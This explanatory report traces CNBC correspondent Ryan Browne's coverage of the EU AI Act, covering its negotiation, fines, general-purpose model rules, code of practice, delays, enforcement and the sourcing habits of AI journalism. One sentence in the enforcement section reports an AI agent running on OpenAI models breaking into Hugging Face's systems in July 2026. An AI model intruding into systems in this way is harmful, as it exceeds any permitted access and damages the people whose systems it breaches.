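# Ryan Browne's CNBC coverage of the EU AI Act, from the 2023 deal to implementation

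## Who is Ryan Browne, and what law was he covering?

Ryan Browne is a technology correspondent for CNBC, the American business news network, and works from its main European bureau in London. He covers subjects including financial technology, video games, regulation and artificial intelligence. EU institutions negotiated the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, between 2021 and 2024 and have been phasing it in since. This account draws on speaker biographies, an interview, official records and other outlets' reporting. It does not use CNBC's own articles, so it gives only the dates and headlines of Browne's stories.

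### Post and beat

Most of what is on record about Browne's job comes from conference organisers. *Ryan Browne*, a speaker biography from the mobile industry trade fair MWC Barcelona, lists his focus as corporate news in Europe and his areas as financial technology, digital policy, the business of video games, and the "opportunities and threats" of AI. London Tech Week's biography, also titled *Ryan Browne*, has nearly the same list, but with "regulation" instead of digital policy. He had two sessions at London Tech Week in June 2024, three weeks after EU governments approved the AI Act: a fireside chat on digitisation and a panel on the future of gaming.

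The organisers mostly highlight his work on companies. London Tech Week credits him with leading CNBC's coverage of a ranking of financial technology firms, with a video series explaining cryptocurrency, and with scoops on the departure of a founding partner from the investment firm Hoxton Ventures and on a funding round at Synthesia, an AI company that Nvidia backs. MWC Barcelona mentions his interviews with the heads of Revolut and Klarna, two large European financial technology firms, and with a former head of the streaming site Twitch. In Eventible's *Ryan Browne*, an undated profile in the first person, he lists his focus as crypto, video games and startups, and does not mention regulation. That profile may well be older than the others, since it gives NFTs (digital certificates of ownership that boomed in 2021) as an example of a new trend, but without a date it is weak evidence that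 his beat moved towards policy. According to the profile, he also writes for CNBC's website, presents videos and has contributed to *Beyond the Valley*, CNBC's podcast on technology outside the United States.

In an interview that appears in Talking Biz News' *How CNBC tech reporter Browne approaches his beat*, Cole Garry of SBS Communications described Browne as concentrating on European companies but also having covered major American and global stories. Browne did not dispute this, and advised press officers to look at what he has already written.

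Speaker biographies are promotional, and speakers often write their own. They are good evidence of Browne's job and beat, but not of how much time he spent on any one subject. They suggest that he covered the AI Act as one policy story on a largely corporate beat, unlike a Brussels reporter who follows a bill through its committees.

### How the AI Act works

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a product regulation that places duties on the companies that develop AI systems and the organisations that use them professionally. It covers any product or service offered in the EU that uses AI, whether the supplier is a Silicon Valley giant or a local startup, as the Associated Press explained in ABC News' *The European Union's world-first artificial intelligence rules are officially taking effect*. It exempts private, non-professional use and systems solely for military, national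 security or scientific research purposes.

The Act imposes stricter duties on riskier AI systems, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels of risk. The Act bans uses that pose an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring, in which an authority or a company ranks people by their behaviour or personal characteristics. Software that sorts job applicants' CVs is high-risk, so employers may use it only if it meets certain requirements. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a press release from the day of its vote, summarises these as assessing and reducing risks, keeping logs of use, being transparent and accurate, and ensuring human oversight. Limited-risk systems carry a duty of disclosure, so anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it as artificial. Spam filters, like most AI systems, pose minimal risk and carry no obligations under the scheme.

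The Act classifies each use of a technology, so the same technology can fall under several risk levels. In principle, the Act prohibits police from running facial recognition on live footage of a public square. The exceptions are narrow, such as a targeted search for a missing person, and require prior authorisation with limits on time and place. Running the same software on recorded footage is high-risk, and police need a judge's authorisation and a link to a criminal offence. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools and treats it as high-risk elsewhere. The Commission now counts nine prohibited practices. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025, and a 2026 amendment added the ninth, which covers systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

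Classifying AI by its use works less well for models that can be used for many things. The model behind a chatbot can write a birthday poem or screen job applicants, and its developer may never learn which. The Act therefore has a separate category for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT. All providers of these models must meet some transparency requirements. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, must also test them and report incidents. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.

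The figure that travelled furthest in coverage of the Act was the top fine. Under Article 99, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* reproduces, anyone who engages in a prohibited practice faces a fine of up to 35 million euros or, in the case of a company, up to 7% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher. If T is that turnover, the ceiling is

max(€35 million, 0.07 × T).

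The Act's maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7% of a company's turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of 1 billion euros could therefore be fined up to 70 million. Below a turnover of 500 million, the fixed sum is higher, so a company with a turnover of 200 million could still be fined up to 35 million, or 17.5% of its turnover. To spare small and medium-sized firms this effect, the Act uses the lower amount for them. A startup with a turnover of 10 million euros could be fined at most 700,000.

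These maximums apply only to the bans. For most other breaches, the ceiling is 15 million euros or 3% of turnover, which means 30 million for the billion-euro company. For giving the authorities false or misleading information, it is 7.5 million or 1%. A separate provision, the European Commission's *Article 101*, allows the Commission itself to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 15 million euros or 3%, again whichever is higher. News reports did not always distinguish between the tiers. The Next Web's *EU finally adopts AI Act, marking a ‘new era’ for artificial intelligence* (2024) reported that breaches could lead to fines of 7% of global turnover, but that maximum applies to banned practices such as social scoring, not to a recruitment tool with poor record-keeping.

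### From proposal to entry into force

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law on 21 April 2021. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, and the directly elected Parliament then had to agree on a text. The Council had its negotiating position by late 2022, and the Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act*. ChatGPT came out between the proposal and those amendments. It had no obvious place in the Commission's draft, which assigned levels of risk to particular uses.

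The Parliament, Council and Commission settled their differences in a closed negotiation called a trilogue. The talks nearly failed over general-purpose models, then mostly called foundation models. Bareis (2023), writing just before the last round, dated the deadlock to a session on 10 November, when Germany, France and Italy refused to accept tighter rules for such models. The Parliament and Spain, which then held the Council's presidency, had proposed a tiered system with stricter rules for "high-impact" models. Fortune (2023) reported that the three governments wanted developers such as OpenAI to regulate themselves, and the stricter rules to apply to whoever provided a high-risk application.

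The underlying dispute was over who should bear the burden of regulation. If risk comes from use, there is a case for regulating the company that chooses the use, and the three governments also feared that binding rules would impede innovation and hurt their domestic businesses. Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, both developers of such models, reportedly lobbied for the same position. But a small firm that builds a product on someone else's model cannot see how the model was made and will struggle to answer for flaws it did not introduce. The compromise addressed that concern. Thierry Breton (2023) explained in *Statement by Commissioner Breton* that developers would have to share important information with the companies downstream of them, many of them small. Breton was then the commissioner in charge of the file and had good reason to praise the outcome, but the two tiers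 he described, transparency for all models and further obligations for the most powerful, did become law.

The last round of negotiations opened at 3 p.m. on Wednesday 6 December 2023 and broke off 22 hours later, at 1 p.m. the next day. The negotiators had dealt with foundation models by then, according to Agence Europe. Baccini (2023) reported during the break, in *22 hours not enough*, that they were still divided over police use of AI. Parliament had wanted an outright ban on biometric surveillance, the identification of people by their faces or other bodily features, while governments had asked for a national security exemption, according to The Next Web's *Inside the EU's tentative deal on world-first AI regulation* (2023). The deal came late on Friday 8 December and kept the ban, with a narrow exception for law enforcement. Breton put the whole round at 37 hours. The negotiators had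 reason to keep going, because failure that week could have delayed the law until after the European elections of June 2024.

Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Brando Benifei, one of the two members who had steered the bill through Parliament, called it "the world's first binding law on artificial intelligence". Enza Iannopollo, an analyst at the advisory firm Forrester, told The Next Web that the EU had set the de facto standard for trustworthy AI and that other regions could only try to catch up. But many European businesses worried that they would fall further behind competitors in the United States and China.

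The Council then approved the Act on 21 May 2024. The vote was unanimous, according to JURIST's *EU officially approves world’s first landmark AI legislation* (2024), so the three governments that had held up the talks six months earlier voted for the result. Browne's name appears at this stage, in an outside citation that credits him with CNBC's story of the same day, "World's first major law for artificial intelligence gets final EU green light". The headline is close to that of the Council's press release, which also uses the phrase "final green light" and is listed among the references in Radel-Cormann's *AI Act greenlighted by the Council of the EU* (2024). Not much follows from the similarity, because "green light" is a stock phrase in news writing and editors often write the headlines on reporters' stories.

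No AI Act story with Browne's byline has been found for the rest of the period from April 2021 to August 2024. CNBC reported Parliament's vote in March under the headline "World's first major act to regulate AI passed by European lawmakers", but the citation names no author. Browne may have written that story, and may also have covered the December deal and the Act's entry into force, since the lack of a byline in other people's references is weak evidence about whether he did.

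After the Council's vote, the text still had to appear in the EU's Official Journal, which published it on 12 July. The Act entered into force twenty days later, on 1 August 2024. It was then law, but most companies did not yet have to do anything. News coverage could easily blur this distinction. In March, for example, The Next Web had told its readers to expect the rules to take effect in May. Under the original timetable, the bans applied from February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models from August 2025. Most of the remaining provisions were to follow in August 2026, and certain obligations for high-risk systems in August 2027. The EU has since postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, as Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reported.

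## How did the rules for general-purpose models and the calls for delay play out?

The rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025, although companies, trade associations and the Polish government had pressed for a delay. The same campaign helped postpone the rules for high-risk systems. Browne's confirmed CNBC story on the Act, about the Council's final approval, dates from 21 May 2024, more than a year before the general-purpose rules applied. Other CNBC reporters also cover technology policy, so Browne may not have written the network's later reports.

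### What providers must do

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, including the results of its evaluations, and give this on request to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these companies. It must give separate documentation to companies that build products on the model. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which lets authors and publishers opt their works out of automated data mining, and the policy must include ways to detect and respect those opt-outs. Finally, it must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training.

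The documents for other companies address the problem that had divided negotiators in 2023. They must explain the model's capabilities and limits well enough that a company building on it, such as a startup making CV-sorting software, can meet its own obligations. The public summary is more useful to outsiders, such as a publisher that suspects a developer trained a model on its articles.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its parameters and architecture, do not have to prepare either set of documents. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

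*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, places further duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce EU-wide risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. They must also notify the European Commission that they have such a model, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

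The amount of computation used in training largely decides which duties apply. The Commission's working threshold for a general-purpose model is 10^23 operations, and the law presumes systemic risk at 10^25. The developer of a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations would therefore normally have only the four basic duties, while the developer of a model trained with 2 × 10^25 would also have to meet the duties for systemic risk.

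### The code of practice

These articles do not specify how many tests are enough or how much detail is "sufficient", so the Act provides for a voluntary code of practice. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, 23 days before the duties began to apply. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, with contributions from about 1,000 companies, academics, civil society groups and public authorities. It had been due by May. *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) attributes the delay partly to criticism from American technology companies and the Trump administration. The US Mission to the EU had reportedly lobbied against the code's adoption, according to Verdict (2025).

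The code has three chapters, which the experts wrote separately. The transparency chapter provides a form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter offers practical ways to meet the copyright duty. Both are for all providers, while the safety and security chapter is only for the few companies whose models pose systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

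The safety chapter is the longest and sets out a procedure for meeting the duty to "assess and mitigate" risk. A provider must consider at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, it identifies how harm could occur, tests the model, estimates the likelihood and severity of the harm, and compares the result with limits it has set in advance. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment before release. Setting limits early makes it harder to relax them just before a launch, but providers choose the limits themselves and can make them lax from the start.

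Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless the provider shows that the model is as safe as one that already complies, or the provider cannot find a qualified evaluator. The AI Office receives a full report, but the public may see only a summary, and only in some cases.

Providers that sign the code can use it to demonstrate compliance, while those that do not must find other adequate means. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission also promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the code. It said that for the first year, the AI Office would presume good faith and work with signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment. From 2 August 2026, the office would enforce the obligations in full, with fines.

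Signing the code does not give a company legal immunity. In *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act*, RCR Wireless described the code as "a presumption of conformity", meaning regulators would have to treat a company that follows it as compliant unless someone showed otherwise. EU lawmakers rejected that reading in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), where they wrote that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no such presumption. Only compliance with a formal European standard creates one, and only for the duties the standard covers.

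The sharpest criticism on the day of publication came from the European arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. Boniface de Champris, its senior policy manager, called the burden disproportionate and the safety measures too prescriptive, especially on external evaluation. He said the copyright chapter had become worse because it added complaint procedures and requirements for search engines that the Act does not contain. CCIA Europe also claimed that signatories "remain at a disadvantage compared to non-signatories".

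Signing the code is voluntary, which weakens the objection that it exceeds the Act. The objection would be stronger if the AI Office also judged non-signatories by the code. The alleged disadvantage did not stop Amazon and Google from signing within weeks. They may have had political reasons, but they evidently did not think staying out was the better choice.

A day after the code of practice on AI models was published, Google and Meta had not decided whether to sign it, and OpenAI was still studying the text, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players*. Google later decided to sign. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, it said the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than the first draft had, but that it remained concerned that the Act and the code could slow the development and use of AI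 in Europe.

The Commission's list now has 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the European developers Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way. Meta had still not signed a year later, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list either. Companies that have not signed have the same legal duties as the signatories for any model they place on the EU market.

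### The campaign to "stop the clock"

The campaign for a delay began before the code was finished. On 6 June 2025 Poland, which then held the Council's presidency, took a "stop-the-clock" proposal to a meeting of EU ministers. Helzer and Torres (2025) supported it the same day on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, arguing that the Act's language was too broad, its obligations were unclear and its demands were already penalizing developers and small businesses. At the meeting Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, acknowledged for the first time that a delay was possible, according to PYMNTS's *Possible Delay in Implementing EU AI Act Now Formally on the Table* (2025).

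CCIA Europe (2025) made a narrower case that month in its response to a Commission consultation. It argued that companies could hardly prepare to comply with the general-purpose rules, which would apply in less than two months, because they still lacked the code, the Commission's guidelines and the template for the training summary.

The best-known appeal was an open letter published on 3 July by the heads of nearly 50 European companies and associations, addressed to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and three of her colleagues. They asked for a two-year pause of both the general-purpose rules due that August and the high-risk rules due a year later. They wrote that "unclear, overlapping, and increasingly complex" regulation threatened European companies' ability to compete, and that a delay would leave time to simplify it. They did not oppose regulation as such, and praised the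 EU's earlier balance between rules and innovation.

Most of the signatories did not build general-purpose models. Airbus, BNP Paribas, Carrefour, Lufthansa and Mercedes-Benz had more reason to worry about the high-risk rules, which can apply to the AI they use or put into products. Mistral and Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, were exceptions, and both later signed the code. Once the August date was certain, signing may have been the easiest way to comply with rules they would rather have postponed.

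Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported that the Commission refused a general grace period "at this stage". This left room for the Commission to change its mind later, and Virkkunen had already said she would decide by the end of August whether to pause parts of the law if standards and guidelines were not ready.

On 9 July, more than 40 organisations, including Amnesty International and the European consumer group BEUC, answered the calls for delay in 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). They argued that industry was mainly responsible for the late technical standards that companies now cited as a reason for delay. They also distrusted promises of limited changes, writing that the Commission's first "omnibus", a package that amended several laws at once, had weakened corporate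 sustainability rules well beyond its stated aims and prompted a European Ombudsman inquiry. They wanted an impact assessment and a public consultation before anyone reopened the Act.

The argument about standards is a fair reply to industry as a whole, but less so to a small manufacturer that had no part in writing them. It also matters more for high-risk systems than for general-purpose models, because providers of general-purpose models could rely on the code until standards existed, while makers of high-risk systems had no comparable substitute. Once the Commission had published the code, with guidelines to follow, the case for postponing the duties of general-purpose providers was much weaker. Caroli and Uuk therefore argued that the rules for general-purpose models were ready.

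### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that lawmakers split off the part on AI and hurried it through because the original high-risk rules would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026, and Parliament approved it on 16 June, according to Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

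| Rules | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged | none |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| Machine-readable marking of AI content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |

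The business leaders had asked for a 24-month delay to both sets of rules. They got roughly half to two-thirds of that for high-risk systems and no delay for general-purpose models. The Commission first proposed making the high-risk delay depend on whether standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date for some systems, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The final law instead sets fixed dates, which companies can plan around, but the rules will not start sooner if the standards are ready early.

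Lawmakers gave much the same reasons as the companies had. Standards and guidance were late, and governments were late in setting up the national authorities they were responsible for. These delays threatened to raise the cost of compliance significantly.

The civil society groups were also right to expect the amendment to change more than dates. It narrows the definition of a "safety component", which helps decide whether AI in a product is high-risk, and moves machinery out of the Act's full high-risk regime and into sector-specific rules. Companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure that it is sufficient. But the amendment also tightens regulation in some areas. It adds a ninth ban to the Act, on systems that generate abusive sexual imagery, and gives the AI Office more power.

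The delay also gives suppliers more time to put systems on the market before the high-risk rules begin. If a supplier has lawfully placed one unit of a system on the market before then, it may keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The omnibus did not postpone the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. Providers had already been bound by the rules for a year when the Office gained the power to formally investigate them on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

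The amendment also let the Office supervise more of the products built on these models. The Office generally supervises a chatbot if the same corporate group made both the chatbot and its underlying model, while a national authority usually supervises a startup's product that runs on another company's model. The Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on general-purpose models and want to report the provider, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

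Staffing may limit what the Office can do with these powers. A Commission official told Soares that it had 145 employees, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Lawfare cited a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030. Even if everyone on the two teams did that work, the Office would have 72 people on it, fewer than half the recommended number.

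The question became more pressing in July 2026, when an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. Soares described it as the first reported case of its kind. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology firms, complained that Europe had responded with "silence". Researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to use its new powers firmly. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind that appeal, wanted the Office to focus on the few developers of the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. She expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years".

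The Commission has preferred to start with talks. The AI Office had mostly relied on technical discussions with companies over the previous year and expected these to intensify after August, according to CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Some companies have made visible changes. OpenAI told Axios that it was publishing summaries of its training data to comply with the Act. By late August the Office had not taken action against any company, but it had held its powers for less than four weeks.

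## Whom do the stories quote, and how does he choose them?

Browne has publicly explained how he sorts the pitches that press officers send him, but not how he picks people to comment on the AI Act. A lawyer and a Dutch prince who promotes startups are on record as having spoken to CNBC or CNBC Africa about the Act in 2024, but it is unclear whether Browne interviewed either. Studies of AI news have found that people from technology companies are the largest group of sources, but none of those studies looked at CNBC.

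### What Browne looks for in a pitch

In an interview with Cole Garry that Talking Biz News ran on 17 October 2024, Browne said he would "always be more focused on the bigger tech companies" and named Google, Meta, Amazon, Apple and OpenAI. In Europe he usually follows the larger financial technology firms and other highly valued private companies, such as Klarna, Revolut, Monzo and Starling Bank. He called himself "a sucker" for emerging technologies and for how the biggest companies use them.

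Browne was less likely to read pitches from small or early-stage startups and generally preferred companies with revenue above £100 million, but he allowed exceptions to both. A startup could interest him if it was doing something groundbreaking or working differently from its rivals, and his readers would find it slightly more interesting if large companies wanted to invest in or work with it. He also acknowledged that startups often could not meet the revenue figure. Synthesia, the subject of one of the scoops in his London Tech Week biography, fits these exceptions well. It was a startup raising money, but it worked on AI and had Nvidia as a backer.

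Garry had asked how press officers should think about Browne's coverage areas, so Browne gave advice on his whole beat and did not mention the AI Act. The advice also covers only which emails he opens, which is one part of finding sources. A Commission official does not pitch a regulation the way a startup pitches a product, and a reporter covering a vote in Parliament usually seeks out officials and lawyers himself. Browne may also be less strict in practice, because he said he could not reply to every pitch, which gives him good reason to discourage the weaker ones.

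If he applied the same preferences to the AI Act, they would suit some parts of the law better than others. Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI all develop general-purpose models, so a reporter who follows them closely is well placed to cover the rules for those models and the argument over the code of practice. The high-risk rules also affect employers, schools and small software suppliers, few of which would have the £100 million in revenue that Browne prefers. That was about €120 million at the time, whereas the EU generally counts a company as small or medium-sized only if it has fewer than 250 employees and a turnover of no more than €50 million. Most of the firms that qualify for the Act's lower cap on fines would therefore fall well short of his preferred revenue.

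This matters because one of the main arguments about the law was over its cost to small firms. A ten-person company that makes CV-sorting software could probably explain better than Google what the record-keeping duties cost such a firm, but it would need an unusual product or a well-known investor to catch Browne's attention. A trade association could speak for it, although many also represent much larger companies with different interests. But CNBC is a business network, and a fine of 3% of Google's turnover would matter to far more of its audience than a small supplier's compliance costs.

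Browne probably meets much the same people when he travels for CNBC. London Tech Week lists Mobile World Congress, Money 20/20, Web Summit and Slush among the events where he has represented the network. At these industry events, a reporter can expect to meet founders, executives and investors. Officials attend some of them too, but digital rights campaigners have less reason to go.

### A lawyer on the March 2024 vote

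The lawyer is Steven Farmer, a technology transactions partner at the American law firm Pillsbury. On 13 March 2024, the day Parliament approved the Act, Pillsbury (2024) publicised his comments calling the Act a landmark for AI rules worldwide and saying that the EU had "moved first" yet again. He said other countries were converging towards the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and that the AI Act looked like "a case of history repeating itself".

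Pillsbury names the outlet as CNBC Africa, which uses the CNBC name under licence, but does not name the reporter. CNBC ran its own story on the vote at the same time, so CNBC Africa may have republished that story with Farmer's comments in it. If so, the story would show only whom CNBC quoted in March 2024, because Browne may have had no part in it.

Farmer's comments are typical of what a lawyer can offer a reporter on a tight deadline. He put a long, technical law into a context that business readers already knew, and he did not work for any of the companies that had lobbied over it. But law firms have a commercial interest here, because clients outside Europe are more likely to pay for advice on an EU law if they expect their own governments to copy it. Farmer's comparison with the GDPR has also become less convincing, because the EU applied the GDPR on schedule in 2018 but postponed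 the AI Act's main high-risk rules shortly before they were due to apply.

### The Dutch prince

Prince Constantijn of the Netherlands is harder to classify. He told CNBC he was "really concerned" that Europe was concentrating more on regulating AI than on becoming a leader in it, according to Verdict's *Europe too focused on AI regulation says tech optimist Dutch prince*, published after the Council approved the Act in May 2024. Verdict does not say who conducted the interview. It may have been Browne, who covers European startups and regulation, but that is a guess from his job description.

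Constantijn is special envoy for Techleap, a public-private partnership that helps Dutch startups grow and works with the Dutch ministries responsible for economic affairs and education. VDS's *Constantijn van Oranje*, a speaker biography, also lists seats on the investment committee of the National Growth Fund and the board of the NATO Innovation Fund, and an ambassadorship for the European Innovation Council. In the private sector, he is a fellow at a Deloitte research centre and a senior adviser at Macro Advisory Partners, a consultancy.

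On the AI Act, it makes sense to count the Dutch prince with the startup sector, because his job is to improve conditions for startups. Readers might take him for a neutral public figure from "Dutch prince" alone, or for a government official from "special envoy". His role does not make his concern insincere or wrong. He had held the post since 2016, long before the Commission proposed the Act, and he was still criticising the EU over AI regulation in a later interview with Silicon Canals.

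His argument resembled the one European business leaders made in their open letter a year later. It is stronger as a prediction than as an explanation of Europe's position in 2024. None of the Act's obligations applied yet, and the first bans were more than six months away, so compliance costs could not have made Europe fall behind the United States and China. The prospect of regulation may still have put off some investors, but so may other things, such as Europe's smaller supply of venture capital.

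Verdict's article also took its main argument from the CNBC interview, and put Constantijn's remarks next to a warning from a House of Lords committee. The committee thought that the British government's narrow focus on AI safety could make the country lose international influence and depend on foreign technology companies. Nobody in the article defended the AI Act. Someone who read both stories might easily have taken them for independent reports of the same concern.

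### Why lawyers are easy to find

Searches have found no similar record of CNBC quoting a trade association, an AI company, an EU official, a campaign group or an academic on the Act. This does not show that CNBC ignored them, because law firms routinely publicise their press appearances and many other organisations do not.

Pillsbury's notice about Farmer lists four press contacts next to his comments. Cooley, another law firm, did the same when Axios quoted its partner Patrick Van Eecke in August 2026. Gibson Dunn's *Partner Keith Enright Speaks with Bloomberg Law* (2025) promotes an article on how companies' legal teams were managing risk under the Act. Firms use such notices as advertising, to show potential clients that journalists treat their partners as authorities. The notices can include criticism of the Act, and Cooley chose to repeat Van Eecke's description of it as "a messy piece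 of legislation".

Officials have less need for notices of this kind. When Parliament approved the Act, its press release included comments from Brando Benifei that any reporter could use without an interview. Breton also published a statement about the December 2023 deal, and trade associations and campaign groups issue statements and open letters. CNBC could have quoted all of them many times without any of them announcing it.

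Suppose, for example, that a reporter quotes 20 lawyers and 40 officials in a year. If law firms publicise half of their quotations and public bodies publicise one in 20, a search will find ten lawyers and two officials. The results will contain five times as many lawyers as officials, even though the reporter quoted twice as many officials. Nobody knows how often CNBC's sources publicise their quotations, so nobody can correct for the difference.

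These notices also don't always name a story's author. Gibson Dunn named Isabel Gottlieb as the author of the Bloomberg Law article, but Pillsbury gave no name for the CNBC Africa one. So even a complete collection of law firms' press pages would miss some of the lawyers Browne has quoted.

### Sourcing in AI news elsewhere

Researchers who count the sources in published articles avoid this problem because they do not rely on what sources choose to publicise. But they sampled other outlets' coverage of AI in general, so their findings can only suggest what to expect from a technology reporter.

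*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examined a sample of New York Times articles on AI from January to March 2024, when Parliament voted on the Act. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry. The other 33% came from government, academia, civil society and all other sectors. Of everyone mentioned, quoted or not, 61% worked in the industry and only 3.5% came from civil society organisations.

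Barakat also found differences in how the paper presented people. Several articles called people from technology companies "AI experts", while another called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". A story about a judge dismissing a lawsuit by X, Elon Musk's social media company, quoted the head of the research group X had sued, but then turned to Musk's other lawsuits.

Barakat works for The Maybe, a firm that studies the politics of technology, and concluded that the industry's priorities were influencing the paper's reporting. The figures are consistent with that, but they also have a more ordinary explanation. Much AI news is about particular companies, and reporters normally ask a company for comment whether the story is friendly or hostile. A simple count doesn't distinguish between a chief executive promoting a product and one answering an accusation.

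British coverage of AI already relied heavily on industry sources before ChatGPT. In 2018, researchers at Oxford studied eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles focused on new products, announcements and initiatives from industry, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. Industry was also the largest single group of sources, and *UK journalists too influenced by the tech industry* reported that a third of the articles relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. Academics made up around 17% of sources. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* started from that figure and examined which academics get quoted.

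Those articles date from more than two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act, when coverage of AI was mainly about products. Reporters covering a law have other people to call, including the ministers and members of Parliament who negotiated it. But the Oxford team's advice to avoid "canned" quotes from press releases applies to both kinds of story. Institutions and lobby groups issued new prepared reactions at each stage of the Act, and a reporter in a hurry could build a balanced-looking article from them without speaking to anyone.

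Whom a story quotes may depend as much on which part of the newsroom covers it as on its subject. *Explaining Mixtures of Sources in News Articles* (2024) breaks down sources by newspaper section. On the technology pages, 41% of sources were corporate, 17% came from government and 9% were academics. On the business pages, 51% were corporate, 20% came from government and 6% came from industry groups. On the world news pages, 54% came from government.

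An article on the AI Act could reasonably appear in any of these sections. If it had ten sources, about four would come from companies and two from government under the pattern of the technology pages, while five or six would come from government under that of the world news pages. Browne is a technology correspondent for a business network, which suggests more company sources, but a vote of EU ministers is government news. These averages therefore do not firmly predict the mix of sources in his 21 May 2024 story on the Council's approval.

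It is also uncertain how much the choice of sources affects what readers take away. Vicsek, Fehér and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, found that AI coverage in three leading American daily newspapers was mostly cautious in tone and gave more attention to everyday uses than to speculation about the future. The tone was more positive when developers or vendors were the only people discussing their own tools. The sources may have caused the difference, or reporters may look for fewer outside opinions on minor product launches.

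Stories about regulation could show the opposite effect. A company that praises its own chatbot may well complain about the law that governs it, so an article on the AI Act that quoted only companies might be positive about AI but negative about the Act. But companies disagree too. Google signed the code of practice and Meta did not, so an article that quoted only one of them would have misled readers about what the industry thought.
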